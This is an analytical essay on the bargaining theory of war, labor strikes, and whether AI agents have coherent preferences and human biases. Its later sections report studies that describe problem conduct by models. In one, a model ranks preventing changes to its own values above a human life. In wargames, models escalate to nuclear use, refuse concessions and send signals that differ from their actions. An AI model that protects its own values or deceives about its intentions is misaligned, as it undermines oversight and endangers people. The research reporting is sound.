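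Lake doesn't think private information was an important obstacle. The failures of information in Washington and Baghdad were largely self-inflicted, because each side deluded itself. He adds that the theory ignores the cost of governing a country after the war and the domestic interest groups that contributed to the invasion of Iraq. He concludes that we need a new behavioral theory of war, one that starts from how people actually make decisions.

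Debs and Monteiro disagree, arguing in a summary of their article *Known Unknowns* that a theory connecting shifts in power to war can account for the invasion of Iraq without misperception or irrationality. A commentary in Washington Monthly objects that Debs and Monteiro treat a strike on a few nuclear facilities as too costly, although the United States then occupied the country for nearly a decade. It also quotes Lake's reply that a rational model that predicts preventive war is not necessarily the right model of this war.

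Lake's argument seems stronger. Debs and Monteiro may well have shown that rational governments could have fought such a war, but to show that these governments were rational, they would also need evidence of what the leaders believed and why. Lake's critique is also limited, because we can't infer from a single war how common self-delusion is.

### Can the theory explain any war after the fact?

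The dispute over Iraq illustrates the common criticism that the theory can be made to fit almost any war. States always have secrets and their relative power is always changing, so a determined theorist can almost always find private information or a commitment problem. If neither is convincing, the theorist can change the leaders' assumed payoffs until war becomes their best choice.

Jackson and Morelli reply that the payoffs need some natural specification. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't settle what counts as rational. Jackson and Morelli's definition of rationality allows for inaccurate beliefs, so the self-deluding beliefs that Lake describes could be compatible with it. Those beliefs are clearly irrational by the stricter standard that Fearon borrowed from Harsanyi. The share of wars that we blame on irrationality therefore depends partly on how we define rationality.

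The theory makes predictions about what should raise or lower the risk of war, but they are difficult to check. *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) shows that a finite amount of noisy information about relative strength can make war between rational parties more likely, and that war becomes less likely only in the very long run. Small changes to a model can also reverse its conclusions. For example, some changes to the timing of offers remove the risk-return trade-off.

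### Is what remains unexplained just noise?

Gartzke's comparison of war to a coin toss assumes that rational states take everything they can predict into account when they bargain, so any remaining errors must be unpredictable. If some observable fact, such as a new government, made states likely to underestimate their rivals, rational states would notice this and correct for it. Gartzke compares a rational state to an archer who allows for the wind and the distance but still can't land every arrow in the same spot.

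Gartzke illustrated the argument with two states, A and B, that divide $100 and have equal chances of winning a war. War costs A $20. It costs B an amount that only B knows, with every amount between $0 and C equally likely. Gartzke concluded that war would follow half the time. Researchers could then test the theory by checking whether about half of all suitable crises ended in war.

Coletta and Gartzke (2003) found in *Testing War in the Error Term* that this calculation mistakenly left out A's own cost of war. Suppose A demands 50 + x. B fights if its cost is below x, which has probability x/C. If B accepts, A gets x + 20 more than it would from fighting. A therefore chooses x to maximize (1 − x/C)(x + 20), which gives x = (C − 20)/2. The probability of war is then 1/2 − 10/C, which is 30% if C is 50 and 10% if C is 25.

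The correction makes the theory harder to test. Even with a large sample of crises, a researcher doesn't know what share the theory predicts should have ended in war, because this depends on A's cost and on the range of costs that B might have. Coletta and Gartzke warn, for example, that democracies may not fight less often even if they have higher costs of war, because the distribution of their opponents' costs may differ too.

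Gartzke is right that fully rational parties would make only unpredictable errors. Biased leaders make predictable ones, so we can look for irrationality by looking for predictable errors. If leaders without combat experience are too certain of their information, as Schub argues, we can use leaders' combat records to predict which crises are more dangerous. Human wars may therefore be easier to predict than wars between rational parties would be.

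### How much more rational agents could change

Irrationality and divided states both seem to account for a substantial part of the theory's misfit with human wars, but putting a percentage on each would be misleading. The evidence that people are biased is strong, but most of it comes from experiments in which nobody risks a war, and some of the same biases can favor peace. The evidence that leaders' interests matter is less experimental, though these interests can explain some costly wars even if nobody made a mistake. The two causes are also hard to separate, as the Iraq War shows.

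More rational agents could reduce the part that comes from bias, provided they don't learn the same biases from the human writing that language models train on. Agents with a single set of goals could reduce the part that comes from division, unless the people or organizations they act for are divided.

Neither improvement would by itself make hidden costs observable, so the theory would still be hard to test. Individual wars might become harder to predict, because the predictable mistakes would be gone.

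## What strikes and lockouts show about skilled bargainers

If private information can start fights between parties who are neither biased nor divided, it should also cause costly disputes between people who bargain for a living. Labor negotiations are a good test of this because unions and firms employ experienced negotiators. They also bargain with each other every few years, and courts enforce their contracts, so commitment problems should explain few labor disputes, though they may explain many wars.

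### The Hicks paradox

In a strike, workers stop working to get a better offer, and in a lockout, the firm keeps them from working. Either way, the firm loses output and the workers lose pay, so both would have done better to agree at the start on the terms they end up with. Economists call this the Hicks paradox, after John Hicks. Fearon later posed the same puzzle about war.

Marginal Revolution's *Why are there strikes?* (2007) quotes the economist John Kennan on why the paradox has made strikes hard to explain. If a theory could predict when a strike would happen and how it would end, the parties could agree to that outcome in advance and skip the strike. A theory of strikes between rational parties therefore has to rely on something that at least one of them doesn't know beforehand. Gartzke's claim that war is in the error term follows the same logic.

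Hicks thought most strikes resulted from faulty negotiation, but he also suggested two ways in which they could be rational. A union might strike to keep a reputation for toughness, or one side might have private information. The first explanation also depends on private information, because a reputation for toughness is worth striking for only if the employer is unsure how tough the union is.

Later economists attributed strikes to divisions within the union. In a 1969 model by Orley Ashenfelter and George Johnson, union leaders know what the firm will pay, but the members expect more and would accuse the leaders of selling out if they accepted that amount. The leaders call a strike to lower the members' expectations. The bargaining theory of war faces the same problem because states, like unions, are not unitary actors.

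### How a strike sorts rich firms from poor ones

*Unions, Bargaining and Strikes* (Cramton and Tracy 2002) argues that the typical labor dispute comes from private information, such as how much the firm can afford to pay. A firm that could afford a raise has an incentive to claim that it can't. Cramton and Tracy cite New York City's negotiations with its workers in 1990, when a union leader recalled that the previous administration had said many times that it was short of money and had been wrong every time. The city's budget director insisted that his own figures were sound, but he had no easy way to prove it.

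A strike can provide evidence that the director's words could not. Suppose a union and a firm are negotiating wages for the next 12 months. The workers' labor is worth either 120 or 80 a month to the firm, and only the firm knows which. Neither side earns anything during a strike. If the union knew the value, the two sides would split it equally, making the wage 60 or 40 a month.

The union demands 60. If the firm refuses, the workers strike, and the union accepts 40 only after three months.

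| Firm | Pays 60 from the start | Sits through the strike, then pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Rich (120 a month) | 12 × 60 = 720 | 9 × 80 = 720 |
| Poor (80 a month) | 12 × 20 = 240 | 9 × 40 = 360 |

The rich firm gains nothing by posing as a poor one, so it may as well pay 60 at once. The poor firm prefers the strike. A two-month strike would be too short to tell them apart, because a rich firm could endure it and earn 10 × 80 = 800.

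The union could avoid the risk of a strike by asking for 40, which would earn the workers 480. Demanding 60 earns them 720 if the firm is rich and 9 × 40 = 360 if it is poor, which averages 540 if the two are equally likely. The union therefore demands 60 whenever the chance that the firm is rich is above one third. A takes the same gamble in the running example when it offers B 15 instead of 35. But a war in that example settles everything at once, whereas a strike can stop on any day, so the union can learn from its length how much the firm can pay.

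In *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining*, Cramton and Tracy (1992) allow the firm's value to lie anywhere in a range. In the simplest version of their model, a firm accepts the opening demand if its value is at least a cutoff m, and a firm with a lower value v waits out a fraction 1 − v/m of the contract. With m at 120 and a 12-month contract, a firm worth 80 waits four months instead of three, because it also has to distinguish itself from firms worth 90 or 100.

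### When no bargaining procedure can prevent waste

In the strike example, both kinds of firm would immediately accept a wage of 40, but the union expects to do better by risking a strike. Under other conditions, no procedure can prevent waste, even if both sides want to.

The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, proved in 1983, concerns a buyer and a seller who each know what a good is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. The two values are independent and can lie anywhere in their ranges. Both parties are risk-neutral and free to walk away, and nobody subsidizes the deal. If it is uncertain whether the buyer values the good more than the seller does, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that they trade whenever the buyer values it more.

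*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) gives an example in which the buyer's and seller's values for a good are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Under the best possible procedure, they trade only if the buyer values the good at least 25 more than the seller does. They can get this result by naming prices at the same time and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. A seller with a value of 40 then asks for about 52, a buyer with a value of 60 offers about 48, and they lose a deal worth 20. The parties miss 7 out of 16 worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones, so they lose only 16% of the possible gains.

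The theorem doesn't apply when everyone knows that a deal would benefit both sides. This is normally the case in strikes and wars, because fighting harms both sides.

But another result in Ausubel and colleagues' chapter does cover some of these cases. Suppose a used car is worth anything from 0 to 100 to its owner and 1.5 times as much to a buyer, who can't tell a good car from a bad one. Every car should be sold. But at a price of 60, only owners of cars worth less than 60 to them will sell. The average car on offer is worth 30 to its owner and 45 to the buyer, who would lose 15 on average by paying 60. The same problem arises at every price, and they show that no other bargaining procedure would solve it, so nobody sells a car.

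Jackson and Morelli's country of unknown strength resembles the car's owner, because what it privately knows determines how good a settlement is for its rival. Better bargaining procedures may therefore not remove the risk of war that comes from hidden strength.

### How often skilled bargainers fight

Strikes are fairly rare. Cramton and Tracy (1992) studied 5,002 U.S. contract negotiations between 1970 and 1989, each involving at least 1,000 workers. They counted strikes, lockouts and holdouts. In a holdout, the old contract expires but employees keep working under its terms while talks continue.

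| Type of dispute | Share of negotiations | Median length | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | 47% | 32 days | 63 days |
| Strike | 10% | 27 days | 43 days |
| Lockout | 0.4% | Not given | Not given |

The average contract lasted 2.7 years, so strikes took up less than 0.5% of the time the contracts covered. But more than half of the negotiations involved some kind of dispute, even though the negotiators were experienced.

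To see why holdouts are more common than strikes, suppose the old wage in the earlier example was 45. During a holdout, the workers can slow production by following every rule to the letter. If this costs the firm a tenth of its value, the new wage in Cramton and Tracy's model is the old wage plus half of that loss. A rich firm therefore agrees to 51 at once, and a poor firm agrees to 49 after three months. The workers earn 594 on average, compared with 540 if they threaten to strike. The union prefers to strike only if the old wage was below 40.5.

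The holdout with the poor firm lasts exactly as long as the strike would have. A slowdown costs the firm less per month than a strike, but the firm also saves less on wages by waiting, and the two effects cancel out. The data fit this equal duration quite well, since the median strike and the median holdout both lasted about a month. The holdout wastes only 24, a tenth of the 240 that the strike would have wasted.

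The model also predicts frequent disputes with little uncertainty. If the firm's value can be up to 7% above or below its average, the model predicts disputes in 52% of negotiations, with an average length of 32 days. The actual figures were 57% and a median of 37 days. But the basic model never predicts disputes in fewer than half of negotiations, however small the uncertainty, while the rate in utilities was 43%. Adding a fixed cost of starting a dispute can fix this. In their 2002 survey, Cramton and Tracy report that a fixed cost of about 1% of what the parties are bargaining over halves the predicted dispute rate.

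### Testing the private-information explanation

One test is whether strikes become more common when the economy is strong. Studies by Kennan and others suggest that they do, though the evidence is mixed. Susan Vroman found that strikes in US manufacturing between 1957 and 1984 were more frequent but shorter when unemployment was low. Alan Harrison and Mark Stewart found the same pattern in Canadian manufacturing, but in other industries strikes were no more frequent in booms. A study of 6,000 British negotiations in the 1980s found more strikes where jobs were scarce.

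A model in which the union can only strike can't easily explain Vroman's pattern of more frequent but shorter strikes in booms, because in that model anything that makes strikes more frequent should also make them longer. A model that also lets the union hold out can explain both changes. In a boom, firms have more to lose from a dispute, so they settle faster. Striking workers can also find temporary jobs more easily, so unions strike in some disputes where they would otherwise have held out. This explanation is plausible, but Cramton and Tracy developed the holdout model partly to explain this pattern.

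Wages are a less useful test of the theory. If long strikes reveal that a firm is less profitable, longer strikes should end in lower wages. Sheena McConnell found that wages fell by 3% per 100 days of strike in the United States, while David Card found no fall in Canada. But the prediction reverses if the workers have the private information, so either result can fit the theory.

In *An Empirical Test of an Asymmetric Information Model of Strikes*, Tracy tested the role of uncertainty more directly, using major US negotiations from 1973 to 1977. He used swings in a firm's stock price to measure how unsure the union was about the firm's future profits. Firms with more volatile stocks had more and longer strikes, because of swings specific to the firm rather than movements of the whole market. The theory predicts this, since a firm is more likely to have secrets about itself than about the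 economy. In later data, though, the relationship held only until 1981, and Japanese industries showed the opposite pattern.

### Self-serving bias

Skilled bargainers may also fail to agree because of self-serving bias, the tendency to see whatever benefits oneself as fair or likely. Each side honestly thinks it deserves more, which shrinks the bargaining range in the same way that overconfidence about a war does.

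*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants tried to settle a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. They knew that delay would cost them money and that a judge's award would apply if they failed to settle. When participants learned which side they were on before reading the evidence, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Because both sides read the same evidence, private information about the case can't explain the difference.

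In *Choosing the Wrong Pond* (1996), Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein asked the heads of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which districts were comparable to theirs. The average salary in the districts the unions chose was about $700 higher than in those the boards chose, and strikes were more likely where the gap was larger. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a history of bitter disputes could lead the two sides to choose different comparisons.

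Tracy's results don't clearly show whether private information or bias causes strikes, because uncertain profits leave more room for both secrets and wishful thinking. Market-wide swings made no difference, which slightly favors private information, since people can be wishful about the economy too. A better test would be to give the union full access to the firm's accounts. Strikes should nearly disappear if private information causes them, but many should remain if bias does, because each side would read the same accounts in its own favor.

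AI agents without self-serving bias could still have disputes that come from secrets, so the benefit of removing the bias depends on how many disputes it causes. The experiment suggests that it could cause a large share of them, at least when both sides have the same facts but can interpret them differently.

### Would faster offers end disputes?

The three-month strike example has a flaw that matters for agents that can exchange offers in milliseconds. Once the firm refuses 60, the union concludes that the firm is poor. Each further day on strike then costs the workers money and gains them nothing, so the union would like to ask for 40 immediately. But a rich firm that expects this will also refuse 60.

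If the union can lower its demand after a fraction D of the contract has passed, a rich firm will pay at most 40 + 80D at the start. This is 60 if the union has to wait three months, about 47 if it has to wait one month, and 40.2 if it has to wait one day. As D approaches zero, so does the length of the strike, and the union gets hardly more than it would from a poor firm.

This is an example of the Coase conjecture. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on bargaining illustrate it with a government that is the only seller of a country's public land. The government wants to charge a high price, but after selling to the buyers willing to pay the most, it will be tempted to cut the price for the rest. Buyers expect the cut and wait for it, so the government in effect competes with its own later sales.

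The same reasoning applies to war. In the running example, A offers 15 because the offer is final. If A could revise it before any fighting began, a refusal would reveal that B probably has a low cost of war, and A would raise the offer to 35. A high-cost B would then refuse 15 too, so A might as well offer 35 at the start, and there would be no war. A's inability to commit prevents war here, although it causes war in other cases. An agent in A's position that could bind itself to a final offer would gain 6 on average, but the 40% risk of war would return.

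Speed alone is clearly not enough to end disputes, since human negotiators can revise an offer within hours and the median strike still lasted 27 days. Whether delay survives depends on what the parties can do besides revise their offers. Kennan and Wilson (1989), in *Strategic Bargaining Models and Interpretation of Strike Data*, compared three kinds of model with strikes in Canada and the United States:

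- In screening models, the union lowers its demand over time. Under the usual assumptions, disputes vanish as the time between offers approaches zero.
- In signaling models, the firm shows that it is poor by delaying its reply, and the union can't improve its offer while it waits. Long disputes survive however quickly the parties could reply.
- In attrition models, neither side can compromise, and whichever can hold out longer gets its terms.

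Delay can also persist when both sides have secrets. Cramton, in an earlier paper also called *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, studied two parties who can't commit and don't know whether a deal is worthwhile. They have to learn about each other before they can agree, and they often reach a deal only after costly delay. A buyer who might receive a better offer elsewhere also has a reason to wait. In the used-car example, faster offers would not help, because the result covers every procedure, including those that take place over time.

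Agents that exchange offers in milliseconds would probably waste less when only one side has a secret, the secret is about that side's own costs, and the other side can't commit to a final offer. They would have no such advantage if the secret were military strength. The benefit of speed also depends on how much the sides lose by waiting between offers, not on the time on a clock. A millisecond is negligible in a dispute over next year's wages, but it may be long enough to lose a race to strike first.

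### How far the comparison extends to AI agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) includes bargaining among the situations in which private information could cause trouble between AI agents. Labor disputes support this concern, because costly strikes and lockouts can be common even between experienced parties with enforceable contracts. If private information explains these disputes, AI agents may need to know each other's positions very accurately before disputes between them become rare.

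The choice between strikes and holdouts should also carry over to AI agents. Bargainers usually prefer to put pressure on each other in ways that do themselves less harm, so AI agents might have many small disputes, such as slow or grudging cooperation, and few destructive ones. Starting a war also usually takes a lot of resources, however short the war is, which should make wars much rarer than strikes. This would be less reassuring if AI agents could launch damaging attacks with few resources.

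However, holdouts do limited harm partly because of the law. American employers generally have to keep the old terms in force during talks, and workers who slow down too much risk breaking the contract. Two AI agents with no court to bind them might have no old contract to fall back on, and either could respond to mild pressure by escalating.

Losses in a strike are also limited. Workers can return to their jobs and the firm usually survives, so both sides can use the dispute to learn about each other and then settle. A war can destroy one side's ability to fight before the two sides have learned enough to settle. It can also shift power so much that a dispute over private information turns into a commitment problem.

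## Consistent preferences and human biases in language models

An AI agent without human biases would still fit the theory badly if its preferences kept changing. The bargaining range in the running example goes from 50 to 75 only because A always values war at 50 and B always values it at 25. Most evidence on whether AI systems are this consistent comes from large language models, which learn from huge amounts of human writing and are now the basis for most AI agents.

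### What consistent preferences require

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices maximize expected utility, for some way of assigning utilities to outcomes, exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** Given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. If A can't compare a share of 55 with going to war, there is no point at which it switches from fighting to settling.
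- **Transitivity:** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- **Continuity:** If a settlement is better than losing a war but worse than winning one, some chance of winning would make war exactly as good as the settlement. An agent that refuses to run any risk of defeat, however small, violates this axiom.
- **Independence:** Adding the same third possibility to two options doesn't change which is better. If A prefers 55 to war, it should still prefer 55 after learning that there is a 10% chance that an earthquake will destroy the stake before either can happen.

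The axioms also take for granted that choices depend on the outcomes and not on how someone describes them.

### Do inconsistent agents lose out?

A common argument for expecting advanced AI agents to satisfy these axioms is that others could exploit them if they didn't. Suppose an agent owns a copper mine but prefers an oil field to the mine, a port to the oil field, and the mine to the port. A trader offers it the oil field for the mine plus a fee of 1, then the port for the oil field plus another 1, then the mine for the port plus another 1. The agent accepts each trade because it prefers what it gets. It ends up with the mine again and 3 less in cash, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

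Developers who notice such losses will retrain the agent, and rivals will take resources from agents whose developers don't notice. The agents that remain should therefore come closer to maximizing expected utility.

However, the agent loses money only if it takes each trade without considering where the trades lead. If it foresees the whole cycle, it can refuse the first offer and keep its preferences. An agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself too. If it can't compare the mine with the port, someone might get it to swap the mine for the port and then the port for a slightly worse mine. It can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than something it has already given up. It would then be safe from exploitation without satisfying the completeness axiom.

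The argument from exploitation is also much weaker for war than for trade, because wars are rare. An agent that buys and sells every day will soon lose money if its prices are inconsistent, which is a good reason to expect consistency in ordinary deals. But nobody may discover that its preferences about war are inconsistent until it is in one.

### Larger models make more coherent choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how consistent language models' preferences are by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Models often answer the same question differently when asked again or when the options switch order, so the researchers combined answers from both orders and treated each preference as a probability.

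They then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The predicted chance that a language model prefers x to y is Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if μ(x) is 1 higher than μ(y) and each variance is 0.5, the predicted chance is 84%.

This description became more accurate as models grew. If a model chose at random, a quarter of sets of three outcomes would form a cycle like the one with the mine, the port and the oil field. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its possible outcomes. This held even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as when valuing a Democratic win in the 2028 U.S. presidential election.

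Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is far better than chance when there are many paintings, but a rival who knew a model's utilities perfectly would still often predict its decision wrongly.

Larger models still showed some human inconsistencies. When the researchers offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later, larger models followed hyperbolic discounting more closely, as people do. Under hyperbolic discounting, the first months of delay reduce a payment's value by a larger proportion than later months do. Fearon's model of shifting power uses a constant discount factor, so each period of delay reduces the value by the same proportion.

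Suppose an agent values a payment t months away at 1/(1 + 0.1t) of its size. It prefers 115 in 14 months to 100 in 12 months, because these are worth about 48 and 45 to it now. A year later, it can have 100 immediately or 115 in two months, which is now worth only about 96, so it takes the 100. Such an agent would have a commitment problem, because it could sincerely agree to wait for a larger share and then break the agreement when the time came, even though nothing outside it had changed.

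### Context changes what models will trade

The preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found stayed coherent when the question was reworded, but a real agent usually makes choices while doing some other task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, therefore asked five models to make the same kind of choices in five contexts. In four of them, the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and in the fifth it simply answered the question. They collected more than 1.2 million choices.

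The broad order of preferences among 50 outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings in any two. But 60.8% of the outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least one pair of contexts. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for none of them when it simply answered the question.

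These shifts were more than noise. In a related test on country rankings with Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context made a statistically significant difference in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing how randomly the model picks its words. Chance alone would produce about 5% at the usual significance threshold.

Bargaining depends more on the rates at which a model trades one outcome for another than on how it ranks them. Trhlik and colleagues found that for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Suppose the weight A gives to the harm of war, relative to the stake, varied this much, from 10 in one context to 24.7 in another. A would insist on at least 50 in the first context but accept as little as 35.3 in the second.

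A bargaining range would still exist in both cases, but B would have to guess which version of A it was facing. This has the same effect as private information about costs, except that A may not have the information either. B wouldn't have to guess if it could see what task A was doing and had studied how A behaves in that context.

Averages can hide this kind of instability. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) studied how models choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Changing the order of the cases or swapping the patients' positions changed some individual choices but didn't clearly change the models' overall priorities. That may be acceptable in a policy covering thousands of patients, but an agent deciding whether to accept a final offer chooses only once, so its inconsistencies can't average out.

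Greater capability does not seem to solve the problem either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context of the five models, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, was the least. Trhlik and colleagues let the models reason before choosing, but they found the same general pattern when the models had to answer immediately.

### Stated preferences may not motivate anything

In the bargaining theory, preferences explain what a party does. B accepts 35 and gives up the chance of winning a war because it wants the 35. A language model could give perfectly consistent answers about which outcomes it prefers without those preferences affecting its behavior.

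Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models would work harder for outcomes they said they preferred. The models' choices were highly coherent, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The researchers told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving the lives of people of a certain nationality. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome the sponsor would fund.

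| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high vs. outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Explicit instruction to make an effort vs. no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" role vs. "skilled" role | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome vs. no outcome | 40.5% |

Promising the models an outcome they preferred therefore had a very small effect on their work, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The models could do better work, because telling them to make an effort improved it. They also produced worse work when success would fund something obviously harmful, so they didn't entirely ignore the promised outcomes.

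This is strong evidence that coherent answers in a survey don't show that a model has goals it will work toward, but weaker evidence about bargaining. Accepting or rejecting an offer is a choice between outcomes, much like the survey questions, so a model's fitted utilities might still predict which deals it would accept. They might not predict how hard it would work to carry out the deal or to win a war.

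*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) similarly found that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty described their later actions substantially better than the preferences the models stated. Fearon distrusts a rival's claims about its costs because the rival has an incentive to lie. A language model's rival may do better to study the model's past decisions than to rely on its claims, even if the model has no such incentive.

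### Errors become less consistent on long tasks

A crisis can require many decisions in a row, so an agent with stable goals could still start a war by mistake. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) measures error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between attempts at the same task rather than from consistently making the same mistake. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and a model whose errors have no consistent pattern scores 1.

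The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. On all of these, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the less consistent their errors were. This was also true when comparing attempts at the same question, even though the longer attempts were about as accurate, so the pattern isn't fully explained by longer tasks tending to be harder.

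Larger models were not reliably more coherent. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The measure is a share of errors, so a larger model could score worse on it while making fewer mistakes overall.

This is compatible with the finding that preferences become more coherent with scale, because the two studies measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues measured whether a model ranks outcomes consistently, and Hägele and colleagues measured whether it reliably achieves what someone has asked it to do. Similarly, a chess player can have a stable desire to win and still make different blunders in every game.

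An agent that escalated by mistake in 1% of its decisions would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a crisis that required 100 decisions, if the mistakes were independent. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, some conflicts between AI agents would result from mistakes rather than private information or commitment problems, and the bargaining theory would not explain them.

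Averaging several attempts reduces inconsistency. If half of a model's error comes from inconsistency, averaging four attempts cuts that part to a quarter of its size and lowers error-incoherence from 50% to 20%. A larger reasoning budget also helped slightly, though not for Claude Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world usually can't go back and try again. But it could still consider an irreversible decision many times before acting, and a cautious designer would presumably require this before an attack.

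### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also put models in charge of imaginary states. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes two early studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were also very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario and failed to allow for important differences between opponents. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are out of date.

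Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) note in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* that other studies found that using AI in a wargame doesn't necessarily lead to escalation. They tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Varying the countries involved produced 66,473 questions. In one scenario, a state rejects a border treaty and must decide whether to accept its rival's refusal to renegotiate or send troops into the disputed area.

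Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven models showed some country bias, often recommending less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and the United Kingdom. In the bargaining theory, a country's name should matter only as evidence of the country's strength, its costs of war or the value it places on the stake. Names do carry such information, so the bias isn't necessarily irrational, but it is hard to see why the United Kingdom would gain more from escalation than China.

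In the benchmark, a model makes one recommendation at a time, so the results can't show how two models would react to each other. Payne simulated such interactions in 21 games, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself. On every turn, each side assessed the situation and predicted what the other would do. Both sides then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the signal didn't have to match the action.

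Each model played a side 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself. The table shows how often each model reached or exceeded each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column represents only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 chose a lesser escalation in both of its cases, and a random accident built into the game turned it into all-out war. Payne also reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signaling in 95% of games, but this includes alerts and posturing, so they didn't necessarily use nuclear weapons.

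Even when losing badly, the models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

This seems to contradict the bargaining theory, which predicts that a side expecting to lose should offer something to avoid the costs of fighting. Payne suggests that training may have made models unwilling to capitulate, or that they thought any concession would ruin their reputations. But the game also discouraged concessions, because every game ended with a winner and both sides acted at the same time, so neither could offer a concession on the condition that it received one in return. The results are better evidence of how models compete than of whether they would reject a binding compromise.

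### Do the models share human biases?

Payne's games also provide some evidence about the biases that, according to behavioral theories of war, cause human conflicts. This evidence is indirect because only models played and Payne did not design the games to isolate one bias at a time.

The models' predictions of what their opponents would do are the most useful data on overconfidence. Payne measured the errors on a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000. On average, GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression by 43 points. Claude was nearly unbiased, overestimating it by 6 points, and Gemini overestimated it by 55.

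Payne also reports an "optimism bias" of 135 to 179 points for all three models, but he calculated it only from cases in which a model had underestimated its opponent. Any imperfect forecaster would look optimistic by that measure. So there is evidence of wishful thinking in GPT-5.2, but not in the other two models overall.

The models made their worst predictions in games with a deadline. In one, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Claude's mistake resembles human overconfidence, but an opponent that had been restrained for most of the game could also have misled a reasonable observer.

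Recognizing a possible bias didn't make the models correct it. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn. A model that reasons at length about its own judgment may therefore be no more careful than one that doesn't.

GPT-5.2's behavior under deadlines also looks like the human tendency to gamble when losing. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one, while its win rate rose from 0% to 75%. Prospect theory could explain this, but so could ordinary rationality. If defeat on the last turn is final, a side facing defeat may have nothing to lose by taking a huge risk. Payne adds that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

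A cleaner test keeps the outcomes fixed and changes only the description. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) does this with a choice between saving 100 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving 300, and varies the wording of the certain option. A rational agent could prefer either option but would not switch between them because of the wording.

The evidence on whether models overestimate others' hostility is mixed. Gemini overestimated its opponents' aggression on average, as a suspicious leader would. GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake about Claude, which often went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control, but Claude's own reasoning showed that it was deliberate. The simulated accidents don't directly test for this bias. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one, so the other side wasn't necessarily biased if it treated the accident as a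 deliberate attack.

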